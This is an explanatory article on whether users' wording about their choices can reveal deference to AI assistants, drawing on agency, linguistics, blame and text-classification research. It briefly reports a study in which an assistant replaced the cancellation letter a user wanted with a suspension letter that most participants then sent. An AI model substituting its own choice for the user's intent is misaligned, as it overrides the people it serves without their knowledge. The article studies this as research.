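# Detecting deference to AI through how users talk about their own decisions

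## What counts as deference, and how an indicator is tested

Deference to AI means accepting an AI assistant's judgement on a question in place of one's own. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about illness, money and marriage as well as code. Psychologists, linguists and researchers in human–computer interaction have begun to measure how much people defer to these assistants and whether they notice doing so. One possible sign of deference is how people describe their choices afterwards. Someone who used to say "I decided" may start to say "it told me to". If such wording reliably accompanied harmful deference, a company or researcher could look for it in text that users already write, without running a survey or a lab experiment.

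### One decision told four ways

Suppose a woman leaves her job after talking it over with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. She might tell a friend "I decided to leave", "we decided", "Claude told me to leave", or "I couldn't decide, so I did what it said".

A user who says "I decided to leave" is saying she made the choice herself, and she could say it sincerely even if she had adopted the assistant's recommendation without thinking. If she says "Claude told me to leave," she reports advice but not whether it influenced her, since she may have made up her mind weeks before. Only "I did what it said" explicitly reports deference, yet a program that counted active first-person verbs would treat it as evidence that she was in charge of the decision.

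"We decided" is the hardest phrase to classify, and medical researchers have had the same problem with shared decisions. The Control Preferences Scale, a one-question survey for patients, offers five answers that range from making the final choice oneself to leaving every decision to the doctor, with shared responsibility in the middle. *Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia in Malaysia* grouped the middle answer with the autonomous ones. *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan* put shared decisions in a separate category, which included 35% of its 200 patients. Anyone who searches chat logs for "we decided" also has to choose how to group it, and the totals will depend on that choice.

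### Deference, reliance and over-reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of using or acting on what an assistant produces. A programmer who reads the assistant's code line by line, agrees with it and uses it relies on the assistant without deferring to it. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system they never use or use one they distrust. Handing over an action goes further than asking for advice, as when a user lets Claude send a resignation letter instead of only asking it whether to resign. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this distinction between choosing an adviser to consult and authorising it to act.

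Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the term for what a person does on a particular occasion, and "overdependence" for a lasting habit of substituting the machine's judgement for one's own. A high rate of agreement with an assistant does not establish either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well while merely complying. They call reliance appropriate when the person can tell correct from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

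That definition works only when a decision can be judged right or wrong, and a decision to resign from a job can't be. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements for this reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, offers another standard, under which reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and so may endorse relying on AI for it.

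Unhealthy deference is deference that the person would reject on reflection, or that the assistant's reliability does not justify. Either condition is enough. For example, a user may regret letting a reliable assistant choose her daughter's name, which meets only the first condition. Another may be happy, even on reflection, to follow stock tips that do worse than chance, which meets only the second.

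### Why deferring can be reasonable

A patient with chest pain usually does well to accept her doctor's diagnosis. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the track-record argument for doing so. Suppose the doctor gets 90 of 100 such cases right and the patient, guessing from what she has read, would get 40. Overruling him helps only in the ten cases where he is wrong, and unless she can tell which those are, giving weight to her own guess will make her right less often than always following him. The argument seems to favour letting the expert's verdict replace one's own reasons altogether, and it also applies to any AI system with a better record than its user.

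Lange objects to that last step because an opaque system with a good record can look infallible, and a user may assume that it has already considered whatever she knows. He thinks she should add the system's verdict to her own reasons and give it substantial weight. She would still defer by default, but not when the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when she has evidence the system probably lacked, such as a patient's knowledge of a drug allergy missing from her file.

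Experiments with doctors show that people can defer to AI too little or too much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, while the model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. The physicians with the model would probably have done better by deferring more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which radiologists deferred too much. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product, and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. On those 12, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3%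 to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A user who says "I went with the AI" may therefore have made either a good decision or a bad one.

### Sense of agency, locus of control and linguistic agency

Wording might reveal deference because it might reveal how much control a person feels. Researchers have several concepts of felt control, which apply to different things.

The sense of agency is the experience of causing a particular action of one's own and, through it, events in the world. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) follow earlier psychologists in dividing it into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. Experimenters usually measure it indirectly, through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they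 were. The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer to whether they caused an outcome. According to *The experience of agency*, that answer draws on background beliefs and social norms as well as on the feeling. When the woman clicks "send" on her resignation, her feeling of agency concerns the click and its immediate effects. Her judgement of agency is what she says a week later, when someone asks whether leaving was her own doing.

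Locus of control is a person's general belief about whether the events in their life depend on themselves (an internal locus) or on outside forces (an external locus). Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires for decades. It concerns life in general rather than any particular action. Linguistic agency is the degree to which a sentence presents someone as the doer of an action. It is high in "I cancelled the trip" and low in "the trip got cancelled". Someone with a strongly internal locus of control can still say "the trip got cancelled".

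Even the feeling and the judgement of agency often don't match. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had people trigger tones by pressing keys, and found that binding did not correlate significantly with participants' explicit ratings or with a second indirect measure. (A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) In the virtual-reality experiment *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, stronger binding was associated with higher ratings when the outcome followed the participant's action by 200 milliseconds, but not by 400 or 600.

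The distinction also matters for the phrase "we decided". Didion and colleagues describe work by Obhi and Hall in which two people acted together to produce a tone and both showed binding, as if they had formed a joint agent. Obhi and Hall did not find the effect when the partner was a computer, though participants did judge themselves responsible when the experimenters told them they had caused the tone. A user who says "we decided" about a decision made with an assistant may therefore be using a figure of speech, without feeling that the two acted jointly.

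### From a sentence to a harm

A detector that issues a warning based on a user's wording relies on three inferences: from the wording to how much control the user feels, from that feeling to whether the user actually defers to the AI, and from deference to harm.

People edit what they say about AI, so their wording is weaker evidence of how much control they felt. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of workers who hide their use of generative AI, cites research in which reports of one's own use were up to 40% lower than reports of other people's use. An employee who fears her colleagues' judgement may write "I decided" regardless of how much control she felt. After a mistake, the incentive reverses, because "the AI told me to" is a convenient excuse.

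The inference from felt control to actual deference looks the weakest of the three, because people often do not know what influenced their decisions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products before and after reading AI summaries and customer reviews. Participants called the reviews more helpful, although the summaries sometimes shifted their ratings more. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and believed they had judged for themselves. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised arguments from an AI changed people's decisions without detectably changing how they evaluated the AI.

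People can also misremember whether an idea came from AI, so a user who says "it was my idea" may be honestly mistaken. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people produced ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot, and a week later tried to identify the source of each idea and sentence. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for work done entirely unaided.

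People can also feel in charge of work they could not have done without AI. A technology executive in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) felt strong ownership of graphic novels that they could "definitely not" have made without AI, and compared the process to hiring an artist. What people do can also differ from what they decided. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested what happens when an assistant replaces the letter a user wanted with a different one. The study found that 75% of participants sent the assistant's letter of suspension, including 11 who still gave cancellation as their final intention and so could have said "I decided to cancel" in good faith.

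*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, holds that deference is not in itself a problem. A doctor, for example, controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own health. This could disempower her, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what she herself considers her interest. Some people also want to hand over the choice, and in a study of Jordanian cancer patients, 40.5% preferred a passive role. Users sometimes leave evidence that deference went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages the assistant drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". They warn that the absence of such phrases proves nothing, because a person who regrets following advice may never go back to the chat to say so.

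The correlation between wording and harm could be much weaker than any of the three correlations that link them. If each of the three were 0.5, which psychologists would consider respectable, and wording had no other connection with harm, the correlation between wording and harm would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

### Testing a marker

An indicator is a word, phrase or pattern that an observer takes as a sign of deference. To test one, researchers need a criterion, which is an independent measure of deference. Suppose 200 people each answer a question, see an assistant's advice and answer again, so that experimenters can work out who let the advice determine their final answer. Everyone then describes the choice in their own words, and the experimenters look for "it told me to" and similar phrases. All the counts here are invented.

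| | Deferred | Did not defer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the marker | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Did not use it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, which text researchers call recall, is the share of people who deferred whom the marker flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people who did not defer whom the marker does not flag, here 140 of 160, or 87.5%. Precision, which medical researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who deferred, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision drops when deference is rarer than in this sample, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

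F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.67. It leaves out the 140 people the marker correctly did not flag. Accuracy includes them, which makes the marker look better than it is. The marker is right about 170 of the 200 people, or 85%, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 80%. The correlation between marker and criterion is 0.58.

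The readers who label the texts must first agree with one another. If the rows of the same four counts were one reader's labels and the columns another's, the two readers would agree on 170 texts, or 85%. Two readers who said "yes" at random at these rates would agree on 65%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is 20 points out of 35, or 0.57.

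A looser standard of agreement produces a higher figure. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate conversations on four-step scales from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's. A rater who always chose "mild" would also be within one step of every human rating except "severe". A cheaper model screened the conversations first. Its recall was almost 90% for conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the scales, so about a tenth of these never reached the main rater.

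The criterion for deference must be independent of the words used as the marker. If readers decide who deferred by noticing "it told me to", that marker will pass the test automatically. Good criteria are scarce. Raees and Papangelis found 22 papers among 729 search results that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of those tested novices. These metrics score advice as correct or incorrect, so they cannot be applied directly to decisions such as resigning or divorcing.

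The invented table compares different people at one moment, but the worry about AI is that a person will change over time. People with an external locus of control might both talk about being told what to do and follow advice more readily, which could produce the correlation of 0.58 even if nobody's wording shifted when they began to defer. Earlier messages help distinguish a long-standing way of talking from a change. Suppose that 6 of the 30 people correctly flagged, and 15 of the 20 wrongly flagged, already talked this way about bosses and doctors before they first used an assistant. A marker that counted only changes in wording would flag 24 people who deferred and 5 who did not. Precision would rise from 60% to 83%, and recall would fall from 75% to 60%.

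Even a real change in wording may have nothing to do with the assistant. It could come from a new manager, an illness, or a change of topic from recipes to a divorce. To attribute the change to the assistant, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use an assistant during the same months.

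## How speakers of different languages describe accidents

Suppose a guest at a party brushes against a vase, and it falls and breaks. A witness might say "she broke the vase" or "the vase broke". The first sentence is agentive: it makes a person the subject of a transitive verb, meaning one that takes an object. The second is non-agentive, because its verb is intransitive and the guest does not appear at all. (A passive sentence such as "the vase was broken" is different again, since it still implies that somebody broke it.)

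How often people use each of these sentences to describe the same film depends partly on which language they speak. Inferring deference from a user's wording therefore requires knowing what else affects that wording.

### Accidents in English, Japanese and Spanish

The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky and their colleagues showed 16 short videos to 58 English speakers in the United States and 22 Japanese speakers in Tokyo. In each video a man did something to an object, either on purpose or by accident. In one, for example, he snapped a pencil in half and looked satisfied, and in another the pencil broke while he was writing and he threw up his hands. After each video the viewers typed an answer to "What happened?"

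The English and Japanese speakers both used agentive sentences for 97% of the intentional events. For the accidents, the English speakers used them 69% of the time and the Japanese speakers 52%. Okuno and colleagues later confirmed this difference, according to *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a Croatian thesis on wording and blame.

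Fausey and Boroditsky found a similar gap between English and Spanish. Language Log's *Never mind the conclusions, what's the evidence?* (2010) reports from their figures that students at Stanford described accidents agentively 79% of the time and students at the University of Chile 62.5%, so both groups still preferred agentive sentences. Spanish also has a construction that marks an event as accidental while keeping the person in the sentence. *The Role of Language in Expressing Agentivity in Caused Motion Events* gives the example *se le rompió el globo a la muchacha*, roughly "the balloon popped on the girl", where an English speaker would say "the girl popped the balloon" whether or not she meant to. Someone who uses the Spanish construction is saying that the girl didn't intend to pop the balloon, not that she had no control.

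These gaps would distort the results of any program that scored text for agency. Suppose a program flagged people who described more than 40% of their mishaps non-agentively. It would flag the average Japanese speaker in the first experiment (48%) but not the average English speaker (31%), although both had watched the same accidents.

Counting uses of "I" would also be misleading. As Qu and Miwa (2025) explain in *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners*, Japanese speakers often leave out first-person pronouns and are reluctant to make an inanimate thing the subject of an action. If that reluctance extends to software, a Japanese user may avoid the equivalent of "Claude told me to" even when she followed its advice closely.

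But leaving a job is intentional, and the English and Japanese speakers did not differ in how they described intentional acts. The difference between the languages would probably matter less for "I resigned" than for descriptions of what happened afterwards, such as "my savings ran out" instead of "I spent my savings".

### Language or culture?

Fausey, Boroditsky and colleagues also tested whether people remember who caused an accident. They showed 62 students at Stanford and 70 in Tokyo the videos of the 16 events, each performed by one of two actors, without asking for descriptions. The students then picked which actor had performed each event, so guessing would have scored 50%. Both groups scored between 70% and 72% on the intentional events, but on the accidents the English speakers scored 73% and the Japanese speakers 66%. In the Spanish study, the scores for accidents were 82% at Stanford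 and 74% in Chile.

Students at Stanford and in Chile may have differed in how well they remembered agents for reasons other than language. A critic on Language Log objected that the groups also differed in culture and university, and that Stanford students might care more about who is liable for an accident. The Spanish study also included 38 bilingual students in California, half tested in English and half in Spanish. They used agentive sentences for 73% of accidents in English and 63% in Spanish, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 60 English speakers first heard 24 sentences that were either all agentive ("she burned the toast") or all non-agentive ("the toast burned"). The first group later remembered 78% of the agents and the second 71.5%. Wording can therefore affect memory for a short while, but this doesn't establish that it caused the difference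 between Stanford and Chile.

All of these people described what a stranger did, whereas a detector would read what users write about themselves. Toskos Dils (2025) studied accounts closer to these in *Language Shapes Blame and Victimhood in Bilinguals' Autobiographical Memory*. She randomly assigned balanced Spanish–English bilinguals to write in English or Spanish about two accidents from their own lives, then judge how much they were to blame and how much they were victims. Those who wrote in English recalled events they had caused about as often as events in which they were the victim, while those who wrote in Spanish recalled more events in which they were the victim. Random assignment rules out the explanation that different kinds of people chose each language, though writing in Spanish may also bring Spanish-speaking culture to mind. If a bilingual user switched to Spanish halfway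 through the year, a detector could mistake the change of language for a loss of her sense of control.

Speakers of different languages can also describe events similarly but judge responsibility differently. In *Typological encoding of agency constraints causal event cognition*, 32 Spanish speakers and 22 Basque speakers distinguished intentional from unintentional events in much the same way when they described videos. The Spanish speakers rated responsibility mainly by whether the person had meant to do it, while the Basque speakers gave more weight to how involved the person had been.

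Speakers' wording still partly reflects what they believe happened. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described and judged it, and those who thought it was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs. A detector has to separate the effect of a speaker's beliefs from the habits of their language.

### How wording changes blame

People have reason to choose their words carefully when they describe an accident, because the wording can affect how much listeners blame the person involved. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs. Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentive version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". The versions otherwise differed only in a few verbs changed in the same way. Students who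 read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 on average compared with $689. Both differences were about half a standard deviation (*d* ≈ 0.5).

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given her. The panel's verdict strongly affected how much they charged her, but those who read agentive wording still charged her 26% more. A third experiment used the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he "tore part of the bodice" set his fine 53% higher than people who read that "part of the bodice tore", and the wording made a difference even among those who had watched the video.

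Fausey and Boroditsky also searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Courts convicted in 77% of cases whose records contained "burned it" and in 57% of those with "it burned". The experiments suggest that wording could have influenced juries, but witnesses may also have said "burned it" more often when the defendant was plainly guilty. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee analysed over 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. How often writers presented themselves as the agent differed with the verdict they received, but this finding is ambiguous in the same way.

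The restaurant result holds up well in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two experiments with American adults and found effects of similar size. In Croatian, they found a weaker effect on blame (0.18, about a third of the original, according to Posavec) and no effect on money. Posavec then wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian and gave them to 462 people. Agentive wording increased blame in four stories and punishment in none. The effect may depend on the language, or on details of the story such as whether people expect restaurant guests to pay for damage.

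Wording can also affect how people judge an AI. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. Students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when the text made it the agent of the error than when the text presented it as the company's tool, but students with more experience did not. Wording could similarly influence readers who label chat logs for deference, since "Claude decided for me" may persuade an inexperienced reader that Claude was in charge.

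Politeness can also make people's language more or less agentive. Posavec describes an experiment by Wang and McGlone in which readers thought that people who apologised in agentive language accepted more responsibility and felt more regret. An employee who copied a wrong figure from an AI assistant without checking it may therefore tell her manager "I got the figure wrong", because that is how people apologise. If a colleague had made the same mistake, she might tactfully say that "the figures got mixed up".

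### Credit for success and excuses for failure

People also describe a decision differently once they know how it turned out. They credit themselves for success and attribute failure to something outside them, a pattern called the self-serving bias. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies and found a large average effect of 0.96, about twice the effect of wording on blame in the restaurant story.

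| Group | Size of the bias (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.96 |
| US samples | 1.05 |
| Western samples | 0.70 |
| Asian samples | 0.30 |
| People with anxiety | 0.46 |
| People with depression | 0.21 |

The bias was also larger in children and older adults than in other age groups. The figure for depression is a problem for a company that hopes to protect vulnerable users. Most people are more likely to say "it told me to" after a bad result, but someone with depression may be more inclined to blame herself, and a detector that relies on users blaming the assistant would then miss her.

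In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether errors in a movement task came from their own performance or from something beyond their control. Participants could usually tell, but they tended to blame outside causes and were overconfident when they did. A user who blames the assistant for a failed decision may sincerely believe that she had little say in it.

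People may find it easier to excuse a bad choice when an AI advised it. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine following a suggestion that turned out to be wrong, and found that they felt less responsible for the choice when the suggestion came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. If that holds for real decisions, comparing how a user talks about Claude with how she talks about her doctor would exaggerate her deference to Claude when the decisions turned out badly.

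The outcome may also affect whether users say "we decided." *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tended to share responsibility with an AI after a good result and to assign it to one party after a bad one, though that party was not always the AI. Similarly, Cialdini, Borden and colleagues (1976) found in *Basking in Reflected Glory* that students were more likely to say "we" about their university's football team after a win. When *Forty years of BIRGing* (2016) repeated the research, students again wore more university clothing after wins, but the pronoun result did not replicate. The evidence that people say "we" more after a success is therefore weaker than the evidence that they assign blame after a failure.

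### One job change, told twice

Suppose an accountant can't decide whether to leave her firm for a start-up. She describes both jobs to Claude, asks which to take, and accepts the start-up's offer that evening because Claude recommended it. If the start-up is thriving a year later, she tells a friend, "I took a risk and it paid off." If it goes bankrupt after six months, she says, "Claude told me to take it, and now I'm out of work." She deferred to Claude equally in both cases, because she made the decision before either outcome, but a detector that relies on how she describes her decision would flag her only in the second.

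A woman had already decided to join a start-up and asked Claude only to check her resignation letter. Claude called the move a good step. If the start-up later goes bankrupt, she may say "even Claude thought it was a good idea", and a detector could flag her even though she never deferred to Claude.

The effect on a whole group can be large. Suppose 100 people changed jobs after talking to an assistant, and 40 of them deferred to it. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that people say "it told me to" more often after a failure, whether or not they deferred.

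| | If the jobs work out | If the jobs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred and said "it told me to" | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Did not defer but said it | 3 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Total flagged | 11 | 42 |
| Share of flagged people who deferred | 73% | 57% |
| Share of deferring people flagged | 20% | 60% |

The number of flags almost quadruples, while the number of people who deferred stays at 40. A company tracking these flags through a recession might conclude that its users had become far more dependent on the assistant, when they had only had worse luck. Flags would also be rarest when jobs worked out, so the detector would miss most people who were forming a habit of deferring while it still seemed to work.

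Comparing each user with her own earlier messages would remove a lasting difference between Japanese and English speakers, but not the effect of the outcome, because the same person can have both good and bad outcomes. Messages written before the outcome avoid that problem. On the evening she accepted the offer, the accountant might have written "OK, I'll go with what you said", and neither success nor bankruptcy could have influenced that sentence. The outcome does influence later expressions of regret in chat logs, because people seldom regret advice that worked.

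## Reading locus of control from Facebook posts

A detector based on wording must first infer from people's writing how much control they feel. *Identifying Locus of Control in Social Media Language* (Rouhizadeh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2018) tested that inference by comparing 2,000 users' Facebook posts with their answers to a locus-of-control questionnaire. The researchers trained a program to recognise whether the writer of a sentence was in control of events or at the mercy of other people and circumstances. The program recognised sentences about control roughly as well as a human reader did, but had more trouble telling who or what was in control. The bigger problem was that the control people expressed in their sentences was almost unrelated to their questionnaire scores.

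### Labelling 4,000 sentences

Rouhizadeh and colleagues drew two random status updates from each user and kept one sentence from each update, for a total of 4,000 sentences. Three master's students in psychology decided whether each sentence expressed anything about control and, if it did, marked it as internal or external. Internal sentences describe something the writer intended or chose, while external ones describe an event outside the writer's control or mention someone else's power over them. "Claude told me to leave" would presumably count as external.

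The two students who agreed most often gave the same answer for 90.2% of sentences when judging whether control was expressed, and for 79% when judging whether it was internal or external. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. Some of them had found similar agreement on internal and external control, about 76%, in an earlier paper, *Deriving Verb Predicates By Clustering Verbs with Arguments* (Sedoc, Wijaya and colleagues, 2017).

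The program counted single words, short phrases, pronouns and categories such as emotion words. It also recorded sequences of parts of speech and used a parser to identify each sentence's subject, verb and object. It could then detect, for example, that "I" was the subject of a verb of trying, or that "me" was the object of a verb of asking. The parser often failed on informal writing. In a check on 100 tweets, only about half of the subject–verb–object combinations it produced were correct.

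Rouhizadeh and colleagues combined these features with a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. They trained it on nine tenths of the sentences, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every sentence.

| Features | F1: is control expressed? | F1: internal or external? |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.923 | 0.218 |
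| Words and short phrases | 0.885 | 0.702 |
| Parts of speech | 0.880 | 0.659 |
| Verb classes | 0.948 | 0.347 |
| Best combination | 0.952 | 0.718 |

### How much better than a trivial rule?

The score of 0.952 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that flagged every sentence would probably score about 0.92. Such a rule would find every sentence that concerned control (a recall of 1.00), and its precision would equal the share of sentences that concerned control. That share was probably about 86%, because the pronoun model had probably learned something close to this rule. It also had a recall of 1.00, and 85.8% of the sentences it flagged concerned control.

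If 858 of 1,000 sentences concern control, the trivial rule is right about 858. The best model would flag 926 sentences, 849 of them correctly, and would correctly leave out 65 of the 142 irrelevant ones. It would therefore be right about 914 sentences, a modest improvement.

These figures also don't show that the program beat the students, because 0.952 is an F1 score and 90.2% is a percentage of agreement. If two students each marked 85.8% of sentences as relevant and agreed on 90.2%, the F1 of one measured against the other would be about 0.94. Their kappa would be about 0.60, since chance agreement would be 76%.

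The best model reached an F1 of 0.718 at telling internal from external control, the distinction that matters more for detecting deference. If the sentences were evenly split, a rule that always gave the same answer would score 0.667 and a second student would score about 0.79. The model's score would then be less than halfway from the rule's to the student's. Its lead over the rule would be larger if the label being scored was the rarer one.

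Pronouns were almost useless for this task, since "I quit" and "I got fired" both start with "I". Verbs alone do not help much either, because their meaning depends on who does what to whom. Sedoc and colleagues give the examples "I beat John with a stick" and "My father beat me", which use the same verb but express opposite kinds of control. When they grouped verbs by the types of subject and object each verb takes, they reached an F score of 0.721, compared with 0.660 for a standard verb classification.

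Some of the patterns the program learned would cause errors in conversations with an assistant. Verbs such as "think", "know", "feel" and "hope" were associated with external control, and "try" and "check" with internal control, though none of these coefficients was larger than 0.08. A user who writes "I think I'll resign" could therefore look slightly less in control just because she is thinking aloud. The program also tended to treat imperatives such as "Stay focused!" as irrelevant to control. Users often give an assistant imperatives ("write my resignation letter"), so a program trained on Facebook would probably miss many sentences in which they take charge.

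### Why the link to the questionnaire was so weak

Rouhizadeh and colleagues then compared the sentences with the writers' answers to a questionnaire about their sense of control. People who wrote more external sentences reported slightly less control, but the correlation (Spearman's rho) was −0.06, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in ranks. They also reported slightly worse health, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.08 in size. The number of internal sentences had no significant association with an internal locus of control.

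The researchers suggest that two sentences per person gave them too little statistical power. But with 2,000 people, they would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.10. A better explanation is that two sentences are a very noisy sample of how someone writes, and noise in a measure shrinks its correlation with everything else. Psychologists call this attenuation and estimate it with a formula:

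observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the wording score × reliability of the questionnaire)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. For the questionnaire, *Modeling and Visualizing Locus of Control with Facebook Language* (Jaidka, Buffone and colleagues, 2018) reports a reliability of 0.74 for six items from the same scale. The reliability of the two-sentence score has to be assumed. If the scores of any two sentences by the same person correlate at *r*, the reliability of *k* sentences together is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table applies both formulas to the observed 0.06, ignoring its sign, and all the values in its first column are assumed.

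| Assumed correlation between two sentences by one person | Reliability of two sentences | Implied true correlation | Expected correlation with 100 sentences each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Reading only two sentences per person could therefore explain much of the correlation's weakness. Sentences picked at random from years of updates probably have little in common, since one may be about a birthday and another about traffic, so the upper rows seem more plausible than the last. Yet even in the first row, reading 100 sentences from each person would produce a correlation of only 0.25. For the true correlation to be 0.5, two sentences by the same person would have to correlate at about 0.01. Monitoring would then require about 400 sentences per user to reach a reliability of 0.8.

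Sampling error adds uncertainty. With 2,000 people, an observed correlation of 0.06 is compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 0.10, so the true correlation in the second row could lie between 0.06 and 0.39. The formula also assumes that a person's sentences and questionnaire answers reflect the same underlying trait, which is the point in doubt.

### Predicting the questionnaire from whole posting histories

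Jaidka and colleagues used far more text per person. They collected posts from 2,348 Americans who had written at least 500 words each, and trained a model to predict their questionnaire scores directly, without anyone labelling sentences. They called the 1,658 people who scored above 12 out of 24 "internals" and the other 690 "externals". Their best model, which used short phrases and topics, reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.54 for a model given only age, gender and income.

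A rule that called all 2,348 people internal would have a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1.00, giving an F1 of 0.83. If the model's 0.82 is the F1 for identifying internals, the model did no better than this rule, which ignores the posts. If 0.82 is the average of the F1 scores for internals and externals, the result is excellent, because the rule would score only 0.41, or 0.58 if the average were weighted by group size.

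Jaidka and colleagues don't say which they used. The score of 0.54 for age, gender and income suggests an average, since a model judged only on internals could have reached 0.83 by guessing. But an average of 0.82 would be surprisingly high, because no single topic they report correlated above 0.14 with locus of control, and they describe correlations of just over 0.3 as high accuracy for predicting personality from text.

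Even if the model scored very well, it might not have learned how people talk about their decisions. Internals wrote more about supportive families, gratitude and plans for Saturday, while externals wrote more about loneliness, emotional wounds, television and logging in to websites. None of these topics concerns who made a choice. Locus of control was also strongly related to stress in this sample (a correlation of −0.53), so the model may have been detecting stress. If someone going through a divorce tells Claude about her loneliness every evening, such a model could classify her as external even though she makes every decision herself.

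### How much text is enough, and from where?

Jaidka and colleagues' minimum of 500 words may be too low for judging an individual. *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (Haber, 2015) compared personality estimates from parts of prolific writers' text with estimates from all of it. The samples had to contain about 4,000 to 5,000 words before the two estimates differed by less than 10 percentile points on average. Even then, individual errors could be much larger than the average.

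If a user writes 30 words per message, 4,500 words would take 150 messages. A monitor looking for a change in how she talks would need about 150 messages from before the change and another 150 from after it, and errors in both estimates would affect the difference between them. Haber found that consecutive tweets gave a less stable picture of a person than the same number of tweets picked at random, so a week of messages about one crisis is a poor guide to how someone usually writes.

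Scores also shift between platforms. When Haber compared Twitter, company email and company forums, average use differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations for 54 of 68 categories of words. Swearing was 70 times as common on Twitter as on the business platforms, while words such as "we" and "us" were 28% less common. A monitor that counted "we decided" would therefore need a different baseline for each platform. Haber could not compare the same people across platforms, so some of these differences may reflect who uses each one. The same problem applies to using the Facebook findings on chat logs. Rouhizadeh and colleagues warn that models like theirs may need adapting before anyone uses them on other platforms or on text from other years.

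### Hand-coding and word counts

Psychologists were inferring feelings of control from text long before they had programs to do it. In the 1980s Christopher Peterson, Martin Seligman and colleagues developed the Content Analysis of Verbatim Explanations, or CAVE. Researchers copy out each passage in a letter, diary or interview where someone explains why a good or bad event happened. Raters then use seven-point scales to score how internal the cause is, how lasting it is, and how many parts of life it affects. "I lost my savings because Claude picked bad stocks" would score as external, and "I lost my savings because I'm careless with money" as internal.

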